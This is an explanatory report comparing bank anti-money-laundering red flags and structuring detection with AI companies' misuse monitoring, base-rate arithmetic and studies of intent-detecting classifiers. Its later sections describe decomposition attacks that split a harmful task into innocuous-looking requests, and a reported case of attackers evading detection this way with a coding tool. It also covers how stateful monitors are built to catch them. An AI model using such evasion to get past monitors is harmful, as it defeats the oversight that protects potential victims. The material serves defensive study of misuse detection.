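# Anti-money-laundering red flags and the detection of concealed intent in AI conversations

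## How banks and AI companies look for illicit use

Banks use anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring to find customers who use their accounts to hide criminal money. AI companies use misuse monitoring to find people who use a language model to prepare a crime or some other serious harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run large systems for this. Both banks and AI companies are looking for people who have good reason to hide what they are doing, among a great many customers who are doing nothing wrong. US banks have had legal duties to help detect money laundering since 1970, while AI companies have monitored for misuse for a few years, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

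### The three stages of laundering

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through a series of transactions so that they look like legal income. US bank examiners use the *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA)/Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Examination Manual* from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators set shared examination standards. The manual divides laundering into three stages: placement gets the money into the financial system, layering moves it around to make it hard to trace, and integration gives it a plausible legal source.

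A drug dealer who has $300,000 in cash and owns a restaurant can deposit the cash in the restaurant's bank account along with its real takings (placement). The restaurant then pays a consulting company, which pays a second company abroad, which lends the money to a third (layering). The third company buys an apartment and sells it a year later (integration). If anyone asks where the money came from, the company can show the contract of sale.

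FFIEC notes that the stages can overlap and that launderers do not generally use cash at every stage. It regards placement as the stage where a launderer is most exposed, presumably because somebody has to hand over physical banknotes. Laundering is hard for a bank to recognize because honest restaurants also deposit cash, pay consultants and put their profits into property.

### What the Bank Secrecy Act requires

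The main US law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Willkie's *What is money laundering?*, a law firm's primer, calls the word "secrecy" a misnomer because the law requires disclosure. It required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions so that investigators would have a paper trail. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to arrange transactions to avoid the reports, and required banks to set up compliance procedures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it strengthened the rules on identifying customers and extended the system to terrorist financing. Casinos, stockbrokers, insurers, money transmitters and dealers in precious metals now have similar duties.

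For a bank, those duties begin with customer due diligence, for which FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, set formal requirements in 2016. Staff check who is opening an account and establish what activity to expect from it. For the restaurant, that might mean roughly how much cash it takes in each week and which suppliers it pays. The bank must then monitor what the customer does and report certain things to the government.

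Banks file two main kinds of report. They automatically file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nobody finds them odd. A suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgment, because the bank files one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect illicit activity. The bank keeps SARs confidential.

To meet these duties, each bank must build a compliance program with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Regulators examine the program as well as the reports it produces, and failure is expensive. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. When Congress passed an overhaul at the start of 2021, it complained that the regime relied on individual reports and was designed around decades-old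 technology. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would rewrite the program requirements to focus more on results (FinCEN, 2026).

### From a transaction to an investigator

Bank staff never look at most transactions. Software checks them against a set of rules and what the bank expects of that customer, and it produces an alert when something does not fit. Suppose the restaurant's cash deposits double in a month. An analyst opens the alert and looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a second branch or a busy summer. If there is one, the analyst closes the alert and the customer never hears of it.

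If there is none, the alert becomes a case. An investigator gathers the account history, identity documents, related accounts and what the customer first told the bank about the business. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a SAR with a written narrative describing what it saw and why it could not explain it. The report goes into a FinCEN database, which received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025.

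According to FinCEN, 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search that database directly. Sometimes a report starts an investigation, but often it only adds to one. At the IRS's criminal investigation arm, 11.7% of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 originated in a filing under the Act, while 88.6% of the cases opened had at least one such filing linked to the main subject. A SAR that seems to have led to nothing may therefore still turn up years later, when a detective searches for a name.

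This division of labor is why a bank reports on suspicion rather than proof. The bank did not see the drug sale that produced the money, and it cannot search the restaurant or demand records from the consulting company's bank in another country. If it had to prove the crime before reporting, a bank in the middle of a chain would hardly ever report, and nobody could connect what each bank had seen. FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, an appendix to the examiners' handbook, states that bank management should focus on reporting suspicious activity rather than on determining whether the transactions are linked to a particular crime.

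A low standard has a price, of course. Some of the people in the database have done nothing except behave unusually.

### Typologies and red flags

Analysts need shared criteria for what counts as suspicious, or each would have to devise their own. Many of these criteria come from two public bodies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental organization that develops and promotes policies against money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) does similar work for the United States and can also draw on the suspicious activity reports that financial institutions file with it.

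Banks and AI companies both describe how illicit schemes operate. Such a description, called a typology, covers who takes part, what they need, and how the money travels. A red flag is a single observable sign, taken from a typology, that a bank teller or a piece of software could detect without knowing the rest of the scheme. For example, a typology might describe a network that collects cash through many people's accounts, pools it and sends it abroad. One red flag drawn from it would be a customer whose small deposits in several accounts flow into one account and then leave the country.

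The difference matters because a bank almost never sees a whole typology. It sees one or two signs, which can have innocent causes. The FFIEC warns that a red flag "is not by itself evidence of criminal activity". When a bank finds one, it should look more closely to find out whether the activity has a reasonable business or legal purpose.

In the United States, banks and FinCEN share information with each other. On August 28, 2025, FinCEN published an analysis of Chinese money laundering networks that drew on reports filed from 2020 to 2024. On the same day it issued an advisory on how Mexican criminal organizations use these networks. Such advisories give banks examples of red flags, and FinCEN asks banks to include key terms in the resulting suspicious activity reports (SARs) so that investigators can find them. FinCEN then uses the new reports in its next analysis.

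This loop is sensible, but analysts who study what banks reported will learn most about schemes that banks already know how to notice. The lists also go out of date. FFIEC's examples for terrorist financing rest mainly on FATF guidance from April 2002.

### From a conversation to a ban or a referral

The first check on a conversation with an AI model is the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants ChatGPT to discuss violence with people who ask for historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational detail. The model therefore judges a user's purpose from the text of the conversation before any monitoring system is involved.

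The second check runs during the conversation and uses misuse classifiers, which are models that score requests or answers for prohibited use. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each given instructions or extra training to detect one kind of violation, and *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can run several at once. When a classifier detects what may be an attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give the model additional instructions to steer its answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes how the company can also temporarily make the detectors more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules.

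Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company's public list of prohibited uses, running into a block, such as a stopped answer, does not by itself indicate a violation. A red flag at a bank is likewise not proof of wrongdoing by itself.

Some misuse is not visible in any single exchange, so AI companies also look at accounts. Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization. A model summarizes each interaction, then analyzes the summaries together for conduct that appears harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic said in 2025 that, for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it uses the summaries to flag users, has people review those users, and takes enforcement action if the reviewers confirm a violation.

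This kind of review requires stored data. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model, reasoning that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in September 2026. Anthropic's software still detects possible misuse, but the customer can store the data, and the customer's own staff review what the software flags. Those Anthropic consulted on the design included a group to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. These banks have long experience of deciding who may look at a flagged account.

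When OpenAI's software flags an account or conversation in its ordinary consumer service, the company's own trained reviewers examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case up for closer review. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance, a problem bank analysts would recognize.

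The company's response depends on how serious the matter is and whether it has happened before. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects that they may have violated its policy. This gives it more discretion than the practice of confirming violations first would suggest. In November 2026, OpenAI added a milder step for people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported that they get a warning and a pointer to help, lose the conversation and cannot use the service for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

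Bans are common, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its rule on which countries may use Claude, so the figure doesn't measure how many people had harmful plans. Users banned by either company can appeal.

A referral, meaning a report of the user to the police or another authority, is much rarer. OpenAI alerts law enforcement if a user's conversations point to a believable danger that someone else will soon be hurt. It made a little over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). A bank must report a customer it suspects to the government and may well keep the account open, whereas an AI company usually deals with a suspected user directly and goes to the police over violence only when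 the danger looks close.

AI companies also start out knowing less about their users than banks know about their customers. A bank has to identify a customer, while Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company may ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity. The closest equivalent to due diligence is a set of programs through which people in computer security and the life sciences can apply for looser safeguards on their work.

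### Inferring intent from lawful acts

Banks and AI companies can most easily deal with conduct that is forbidden on its face, like a known abuse image or a plain request for help with an attack. In harder cases, each act could be innocent. The restaurant's deposits, the consulting fee and the apartment would each be lawful if the money were clean. Someone preparing a fraud might ask a chatbot for a polite payment reminder, then a translation, then an explanation of how companies in another country lay out their invoices. Thousands of bookkeepers ask for the same things. OpenAI acknowledges that a message may seem harmless on its own while a longer pattern suggests something more concerning.

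Can anyone infer a person's intent from a pattern of acts that are each lawful on their own, and if so, how often will the inference be wrong? Banks have worked on a version of this problem for decades, so they are worth studying, though their evidence differs from that of AI companies. A bank sees the amounts and dates of transfers, the parties on either side, and the customer's description of their business. It seldom learns why a payment was made, but when money laundering takes place, the transfers are part of the crime and the bank has a record of them.

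An AI company sees what users write, and users often state their purpose, sometimes in detail that a bank could not expect from a wire transfer. But the stated purpose may be false, belong to a character in a novel, or describe something the user fears rather than plans. The company usually cannot see what the user does with the answer.

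## What a red flag shows about intent

A bank analyst can see what a customer does but has to work out why. To help, the FFIEC gives US bank examiners more than a hundred examples of red flags, arranged mostly by the product or setting where they appear, such as insurance policies, trade finance, shell companies and safe deposit boxes. That order suits an examiner who is inspecting one department at a time. Sorting the flags by what looks wrong about the customer's conduct makes their connection to intent easier to see.

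### Five kinds of sign

Most of the flags fall into five groups. The bank examples in the table come from the FFIEC. The conversational counterparts are inferred by analogy and do not come from any AI company's rules.

| What the sign reveals | Example at a bank | Plausible counterpart in an AI conversation (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion of the control itself | A customer tries to persuade an employee not to file a required report | A user asks how to word a request so that the company's monitoring will miss it |
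| Mismatch with a known profile | An information technology company starts dealing in bulk pharmaceuticals | A user who claims to be a nurse asks for help with industrial control software |
| Complexity without purpose | Money moves from one bank to another and then back to the first | A user wants a simple answer delivered in a roundabout form that makes it harder to read |
| Sudden change | An account with little activity has large deposits and withdrawals | An account used for months for homework turns to breaking into company networks |
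| Reluctance to explain | A business opening an account will not describe its purpose fully | A user who is asked what a request is for ignores the question and rephrases the request |

Evasion looks like the strongest of these red flags, because few innocent people have a reason to talk a bank clerk out of filing a form. But FFIEC's examples include a business that asks for an exemption from reporting, and banks can lawfully exempt certain customers from cash reports, as FinCEN (2026) notes in an alert on student aid fraud. Evasion is probably a weaker sign in a conversation with an AI model, because the people who want to get around a filter include security researchers who test filters for a living and ordinary users who have just had a harmless question refused. Getting around a chatbot's filter also usually breaks only the company's rules, unlike evading a cash report, which is itself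 a crime.

Mismatch and sudden change can be recognized only by comparing activity with what was expected. A bank bases its expectations on what the customer said about the business or on the account's past activity. An AI company can compare an account with its past activity if it has kept the data, but it can find a mismatch only if the user has told it something about themselves. Either red flag may also have an innocent explanation, since people change jobs, take up hobbies and lend their accounts to their children.

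Complex transactions are suspicious at a bank because each extra transfer brings fees, delay and paperwork. A customer who accepts these for no visible benefit may be getting a hidden one. This reasoning works less well for conversations, where an extra step takes a few seconds and people often ask in a roundabout way because they don't yet know what they want.

A customer's reluctance to explain a transaction is easy to observe, since the bank only has to ask. But it doesn't reliably show bad intent, because plenty of honest people think their affairs are none of the bank's business.

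Some flags fit none of the five groups. Several concern where money is sent, and one, a business owned by "persons of the same origin", describes the owners' origin instead of anything they have done.

Examples outside terrorist financing are dated too. FFIEC's *Change History Log* (2026) lists revisions to the handbook from May 2018 to February 2026, but none to the appendix of red flags. The appendix covers traveler's checks and cash in rubber bands but not digital assets, which appear throughout FinCEN's student aid alert. The five groups should last longer than the examples, since a launderer who uses digital assets still has to explain where they came from.

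### The test of a reasonable purpose

The FFIEC cautions that a red flag alone is not evidence of crime, so an analyst still has to look for a reasonable business or legal purpose behind the activity. *Recognising indicators, modus operandi and red flags*, guidance from the Dutch financial regulator AFM, likewise says that indicators are not decisive in isolation and that the assessment depends on the customer's context and activities.

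In the United States, the test comes from a federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it suspects that the money comes from crime, that the transaction is meant to disguise such money, or that the customer designed it to evade the reporting rules. The bank must also report one of that size if it suspects that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, but only if it "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts.

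Evasion alone is grounds for a report. When activity is merely odd, the bank must first look for an innocent explanation and fail to find one. If a restaurant's cash deposits double and the bank finds no new branch, no busy season and gets no answer from the owner, it has grounds for suspicion, but still no direct evidence of what the owner intended.

Inferring intent from a red flag means ruling out ordinary explanations, so the inference is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of them. An analyst who has never worked in a restaurant, for example, may not think of a catering contract paid in cash.

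The test is harder to apply to a conversation. A company that sends $80,000 abroad normally has a reason that leaves traces, such as a contract or a delivery. A person can ask a question out of idle curiosity, which is a reasonable purpose but leaves no trace. An AI company would almost never act if it waited until it could find no innocent explanation for a question, and it would turn away most of its users if it demanded proof of one. It therefore needs a way to estimate how likely the innocent explanation is.

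### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a sign should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds:

**odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the number of illicit users divided by the number of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the flag appears among illicit users as among innocent ones.

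Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is illicit, which makes the starting odds 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that a flag fires on 90% of illicit users and 1% of innocent ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. These figures are invented and favorable to the flag. In a service with a million users, the flag would catch 90 of the 100 illicit users but also fire on 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that point to real misuse, would be 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

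Using odds gives the same answer, since 1 to 9,999 multiplied by 90 is about 1 to 111. The flag makes illicit intent roughly ninety times more likely, but more than 99% of the people it picks out are innocent. This arithmetic explains FFIEC's caution, because even a flag that is well worth an analyst's time can be a terrible reason to accuse someone.

The base rate, the share of users with illicit intent before any flag is considered, matters as much as the quality of the flag. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct by language models, takes about 8% of real user queries to be malicious, citing work from 2023 and 2024. At that base rate, the flag in the example would have a precision of 89% instead of 0.9%. *PreAct-Bench* works through a case with a weaker detector, in which only 44% of the flagged queries are malicious. But the 8% is a share of queries,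 and one persistent user can send hundreds, so it is a poor guide to the share of users with illicit intent.

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which misuse is far more common than in real life, because a realistic collection would need millions of requests to contain enough malicious ones. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), for example, 185 of the 887 test requests (21%) are malicious. Precision measured on such a collection should not be expected to hold in real use.

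*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) shows how far precision can drop when hidden intentions are rare. It used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to judge whether other models' answers hid some intention, such as steering the reader. In one category, where half the answers had hidden intentions, the judge caught 99% of them, and 82% of the answers it flagged were correctly flagged. If only 5% of answers had hidden intentions, that precision would fall to about 19% by Bayes' rule. The judge's error rates would be the same, but it would have more innocent answers to flag by mistake.

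Detectors of hijacked AI agents (models that an attacker has turned against their users) have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined one that ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

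### When a second flag adds little

One remedy is to wait for a second flag. FinCEN recommends something like this in its student aid alert, where it says that no single red flag is determinative and tells banks to consider whether a customer "exhibits multiple related red flags". How much the second flag helps depends on how it is connected to the first.

If a second flag is as strong as the first and independent of it, it fires on 81 of the 90 illicit users the first flag picked out, but on only about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The probability that a user with both flags is illicit is then about 45%. A third such flag would raise it to nearly 99%.

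Independence here means that an innocent user who trips the first flag is no more likely than other innocent users to trip the second, and that the same is true of illicit users.

Now suppose the second flag mostly repeats the first. It still fires on 90% of the illicit users, but it also fires on 30% of the innocent users the first flag already caught, so its likelihood ratio after the first flag is 3. About 3,000 innocent users remain alongside the 81 illicit ones, and the probability that a user with both flags is illicit is about 2.6%. In both this case and the previous one, the analyst sees a user with two flags.

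FinCEN's alert shows how easily this happens. In the frauds it describes, criminals enroll fake or complicit students and collect the student aid left over after tuition. One of its nine red flags is several unrelated students using the same account for their refunds. Another is a customer's account receiving several refunds, especially for people with no known connection to the customer, and a third is the same pattern in a business account. Several flags also include the money being moved on quickly. An account that collects refunds for strangers and forwards them could match three or four flags, but the bank would have observed only two things.

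A login record is more useful because it comes from a different kind of data. FinCEN also lists as a red flag multiple accounts that receive refunds and are accessed from the same device or the same distant internet address. Shared access would considerably strengthen the suspicion raised by a pattern of payments. It would add less if the account holders were three students who share an apartment and a laptop, because living together could innocently produce several of the signs.

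When "multiple related red flags" fit together into a known scheme, they are more convincing than a random assortment, because the scheme explains all of them. But related flags are also the most likely to share an innocent explanation. An analyst has to ask whether the second flag is much more likely under the scheme than under the innocent explanation.

Likelihood ratios also change over time. According to FinCEN, the more sophisticated rings now send each refund to a different account. A red flag for several refunds in one account therefore picks out fewer of the guilty but still picks out the same innocent people, which lowers its likelihood ratio.

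### The novelist test

An AI company might plausibly use two red flags, one for asking about a poison and one for asking how a laboratory would detect it. Each question is rare across the whole population, and a poisoner might well ask both. If the flags were independent, anyone who asked both questions would deserve serious attention.

Among novelists, the two questions are far from independent. A writer who has chosen a poison for a murder mystery needs to know how the detective will find it, because the plot often depends on that. Students of toxicology and people who have just watched a documentary about a famous case also tend to ask both questions. The innocent users picked out by the first flag are mostly people like these, so the second question may be nearly as common among them as among poisoners, and a reviewer learns very little from it.

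A better second flag would be something a novel does not require. A user who has asked about a poison might then ask when a named relative takes their medicine and who else is in the house at the time. Some novelists would ask that too, but far fewer. How much a second flag adds depends on how rare it is among innocent people who have already tripped the first.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide* measured a similar effect. Some of its harmless cases closely resembled attacks, and the detector flagged these more often than the others. With attacks at 2% of cases, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were lookalikes. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio fell from about 6.5 to 2. A company that tested its poison flags on people asking for recipes would therefore overestimate how well the flags work.

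### A test on Dutch property

Researchers can rarely check whether red flags point to actual laundering, because launderers who succeed are never identified. *The Multidisciplinary Economics of Money Laundering* (Ferwerda, 2012) describes one of the few attempts, in which Ferwerda and the economist Brigitte Unger applied 17 red flags to 11,895 properties sold in Utrecht and Maastricht between 2002 and 2006. The flags included a foreign lender, a purchase without a mortgage and ownership by a company without employees. A typical property had about two of these flags.

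Criminologists individually studied the 150 properties with the most flags and 50 that had fewer than five, without knowing how many flags each property had. They drew on other evidence, including tax declarations and the records of the people involved, and asked whether a lawful or an unlawful explanation fitted the facts better. They judged 36 of the 200 properties conspicuous, nine of them strongly so.

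The conspicuous properties had 5.4 flags on average, slightly more than the 4.8 for all 200 properties but fewer than the 5.7 for the 150 chosen for having many flags. The average did rise with the strength of the case, from 5.1 for weakly conspicuous properties to 6.1 for strongly conspicuous ones. Because those 150 made up three quarters of the sample, the comparison is better evidence of how well flag counts distinguish among heavily flagged properties than of how well they find conspicuous ones.

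Ferwerda then estimated the effect of each flag while holding the others constant. Only two were statistically significant at the 5% level: ownership by a newly established company and an unusual change in price. Each raised the probability that the criminologists would find a property conspicuous by roughly 25 percentage points. Most of the others had no clear effect, although with 36 conspicuous cases the study could easily have missed a modest one.

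The criminologists' judgment did not prove a crime either. They also asked local police and others which people and properties had attracted attention. Only two of the answers matched any of the 200 cases, and both matched the same case. Ferwerda allows that the flags may be poor, or that they may reveal things local authorities do not know about.

The researchers assumed that false positives would diminish quickly once they looked at combinations of flags, which would be true if the flags were independent. In *Money Laundering in the Real Estate Sector*, the book that came out of the project, Unger and Ferwerda conclude that a property becomes more suspicious the more of these characteristics it has, and that some weigh more than others. The second conclusion is more important, because simply counting flags treats each one as having the same likelihood ratio and as adding new information,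 and the regression gives little support for either assumption.

### How well language models infer malicious intent

A language model can process a whole conversation, so in principle it could detect that a user is writing a novel and treat a question about poison as less suspicious. Several studies from 2026 tested parts of this ability.

Models recognize danger much better when users state a malicious purpose. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) gave models pictures with questions whose danger lay in the context. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, failed in 34.5% of cases, but in only 1.5% when the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious purpose. Qwen3VL-32B, an open model, failed in 51% of the original cases. Written safety policies for each category of danger helped a great deal. Given these policies, the small model Gemma-3-12B failed in only 2.9% of cases.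 The original questions test whether a model notices a hazard, not whether it can infer what the user intends. Still, people with something to hide are unlikely to state a malicious purpose, which is when models do best.

Recognizing a harmful purpose and refusing to help are separate abilities. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that disguise a harmful task. A model that gives no harmful answer may have understood the task and refused, or it may have failed to recognize the task. The study found that models with similar rates of harmful output could differ sharply in how often they identified the hidden task. With one kind of disguise, models often recognized the task and helped anyway. A company therefore can't use refusal counts to measure how well its model detects intent.

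*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that classifiers made better decisions about whether a request was harmful when they were trained to identify its underlying intent first. Identifying the intent resembles writing the narrative in a bank's suspicious activity report.

Judging people by their behavior is closer to what a bank does, but the usual scores for this task can be badly misleading. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) asked language models to find employees who were a threat to their own company in a set of synthetic records. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1, which combines precision with the share of real cases caught. But DeepSeek's false-positive rate on ordinary activity was 2.1% and it escalated three people, while Llama's was 81.3% and it escalated 41.

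*Useless but Safe?* (2026) comes closest to the bank's test of a reasonable explanation. It examines whether models become helpful when a user explains the innocent purpose of a question that looks harmful. The models it tested responded to genuine clarification and resisted users who pushed back without adding anything new. In roughly the same way, a bank analyst should be reassured by a restaurant owner who produces the lease for a second branch, but not by one who just gets angry. However, the researchers knew that the explanations were true, and the analyst can check the lease. A model in ordinary use often has only the user's word, and someone planning a poisoning can claim to be researching a novel.

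## Structuring: splitting a forbidden whole into permitted parts

Some schemes consist entirely of acts that would look ordinary alone. The best-known example in banking is structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. A person with $27,000 in cash might bring it to a bank in smaller amounts to stay below the $10,000 daily threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR). People can do much the same with a language model through decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

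### A crime of purpose

Congress banned structuring in 1986. Until then, several federal appeals courts had not considered it a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who converted drug money in small amounts, according to *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from a U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it illegal, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, to cause a bank to leave out a report, to cause it to file a false or incomplete one, or to structure a transaction. Trying to structure a transaction or helping someone else do it is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000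 in a year.

A federal regulation, quoted in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, defines structuring as conducting or attempting cash transactions to evade a currency transaction report (CTR). The person can act alone or with others, using any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner". The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Because the definition depends on purpose, a single $6,000 deposit can be part of a crime and two $9,900 deposits can be innocent.

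The definition doesn't depend on where the money came from. Someone who splits up honestly earned cash to avoid a report commits the same offense as a drug dealer who does it, and the authorities have seized money from people in that position. This seemingly harsh rule exists because CTRs are meant to help investigators find out which cash is dirty. If splitting were illegal only when the money came from crime, prosecutors would have to prove that crime before they could act against someone for hiding the money.

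### Ratzlaf and the shopkeeper

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) considered how much a person must know before splitting cash transactions makes them a criminal. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 on credit playing blackjack at a Reno casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take Ratzlaf to local banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. According to the dissent, when some banks said that buying two checks together would require a report, the Ratzlafs canceled the purchase.

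The government never claimed that the cash came from crime, and Ratzlaf admitted splitting the purchases to avoid the reports. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the two sides disputed whether this meant Ratzlaf had to know that splitting the purchases was illegal. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had to prove he knew this, and it reversed the conviction.

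Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". She gave the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates cash transactions, and so could hardly claim to be surprised. He added that splitting tens of thousands of dollars to keep information from the government was not innocuous.

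After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law. People already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. Congress changed the law within the year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, for offenses completed after September 23, 1994, prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

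Ginsburg's business owner would therefore be guilty today, even if she had never heard of structuring. A neighbor who made the same two deposits every week to avoid carrying a lot of cash would be innocent, although the bank would have identical deposit slips from both of them.

### How a bank looks for it

Under the rules summarized by FinCEN (2025), the threshold applies to the total cash paid in, or the total taken out, by or for one person during one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon has therefore passed it.

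A daily total misses deposits made on different days, so a bank can also add up each customer's cash deposits over a rolling window, such as the latest ten days. Suppose a restaurant deposits $9,400, $9,700, $9,200 and $9,600 within one window. The total of $37,900 may be normal for a busy restaurant, so the sum alone is weak evidence of intent.

The spread of the amounts is more revealing. Restaurant takings vary, so a restaurant that usually deposits about $9,500 should sometimes deposit $10,800. If a year's records contain dozens of deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 and none above, somebody is probably paying attention to the threshold, though not necessarily because of the report.

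Next, the bank looks for people who may be acting together, since the regulation covers them too. Sometimes they have already split the money by buying money orders elsewhere. FFIEC says these money orders may have consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, and often the same small stamp or initials. Linking depositors can reveal a large sum that no single account shows, but it can also produce a false total, as when three employees take turns depositing their employer's takings.

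The last step is to look for an innocent explanation. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume structuring, and may need to look into the nature of the transactions, the history of the account and what else it knows about the customer. The customer may be a business that has deposited similar amounts for years. Or its insurer may cover only $10,000 in cash on the premises, which would produce deposits just below the threshold for a reason unrelated to reporting.

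In October 2025, FinCEN and four federal banking regulators said in written answers to banks' questions that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report (SAR) merely because transactions are at or near $10,000. The bank must also have reason to suspect an attempt to evade reporting. The answers did not change the law, so their main effect should be on banks' habits. Structuring is among the suspected crimes that banks report most often, and some of those reports were presumably based on the amounts alone. Banks may still have their software flag a run of deposits near the threshold, but they need more than the amounts to turn that alert into a report.

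The CTR threshold may soon change. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). If the CTR threshold rose to $30,000, a $9,900 deposit would no longer stand out for being just under the limit, and banks would have to look for clusters below the new figure.

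### Why one request is too little to judge

Decomposition works because many harmful tasks have ordinary parts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. A model should refuse a direct request for help, but the person could ask general questions about how electrical fires start, which electricians, home buyers and worried parents also ask.

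A misuse classifier that scores each request separately has no good way to handle this. Each question is about as common among innocent people as among arsonists, so it barely changes the odds that the person asking is an arsonist. A stricter classifier would block the home buyers along with the arsonist. A more accurate one would not help much either, because the other requests and the intended use of the answers distinguish the arsonist from the home buyers, and neither is in the text being scored.

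Attackers have already used structuring against an AI system outside the laboratory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

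A stateful monitor is designed to detect structuring automatically by storing earlier requests and evaluating them together with the new one, within one account or across several. Designers have to choose how much to store, which requests to group together, and how much combined evidence justifies stopping an answer.

### Following a single conversation

The simplest version works within one conversation. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, which checks each proposed answer alongside the new request and the conversation so far, then either lets the answer through to the user or blocks it.

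The aim is to block at the first turn where the answer would complete a harmful capability. For a harmful goal *g*, Shen and colleagues define this turn as

**t\* = the first turn t at which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1**

where *xₜ* is everything the monitor can read at turn *t*, and *Suff* equals 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve *g*. If a conversation never reaches that point, *t\** is infinite and the monitor should never block.

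Suppose a user with a harmful goal would have enough information after the sixth answer. Blocking the sixth answer is ideal, and blocking the seventh is too late. Blocking the third prevents the harm but cuts off a conversation that was still safe, so it gets partial credit. One version of the scoring gives it half, because 3 is half of 6, and a stricter version gives it a quarter. Any block in a harmless conversation counts as a false positive.

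The proposed answer matters because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on what the model reveals. If the model has given only general principles, the user may still be far from able to do anything harmful. A monitor that reads only the questions can only estimate how much the answers revealed.

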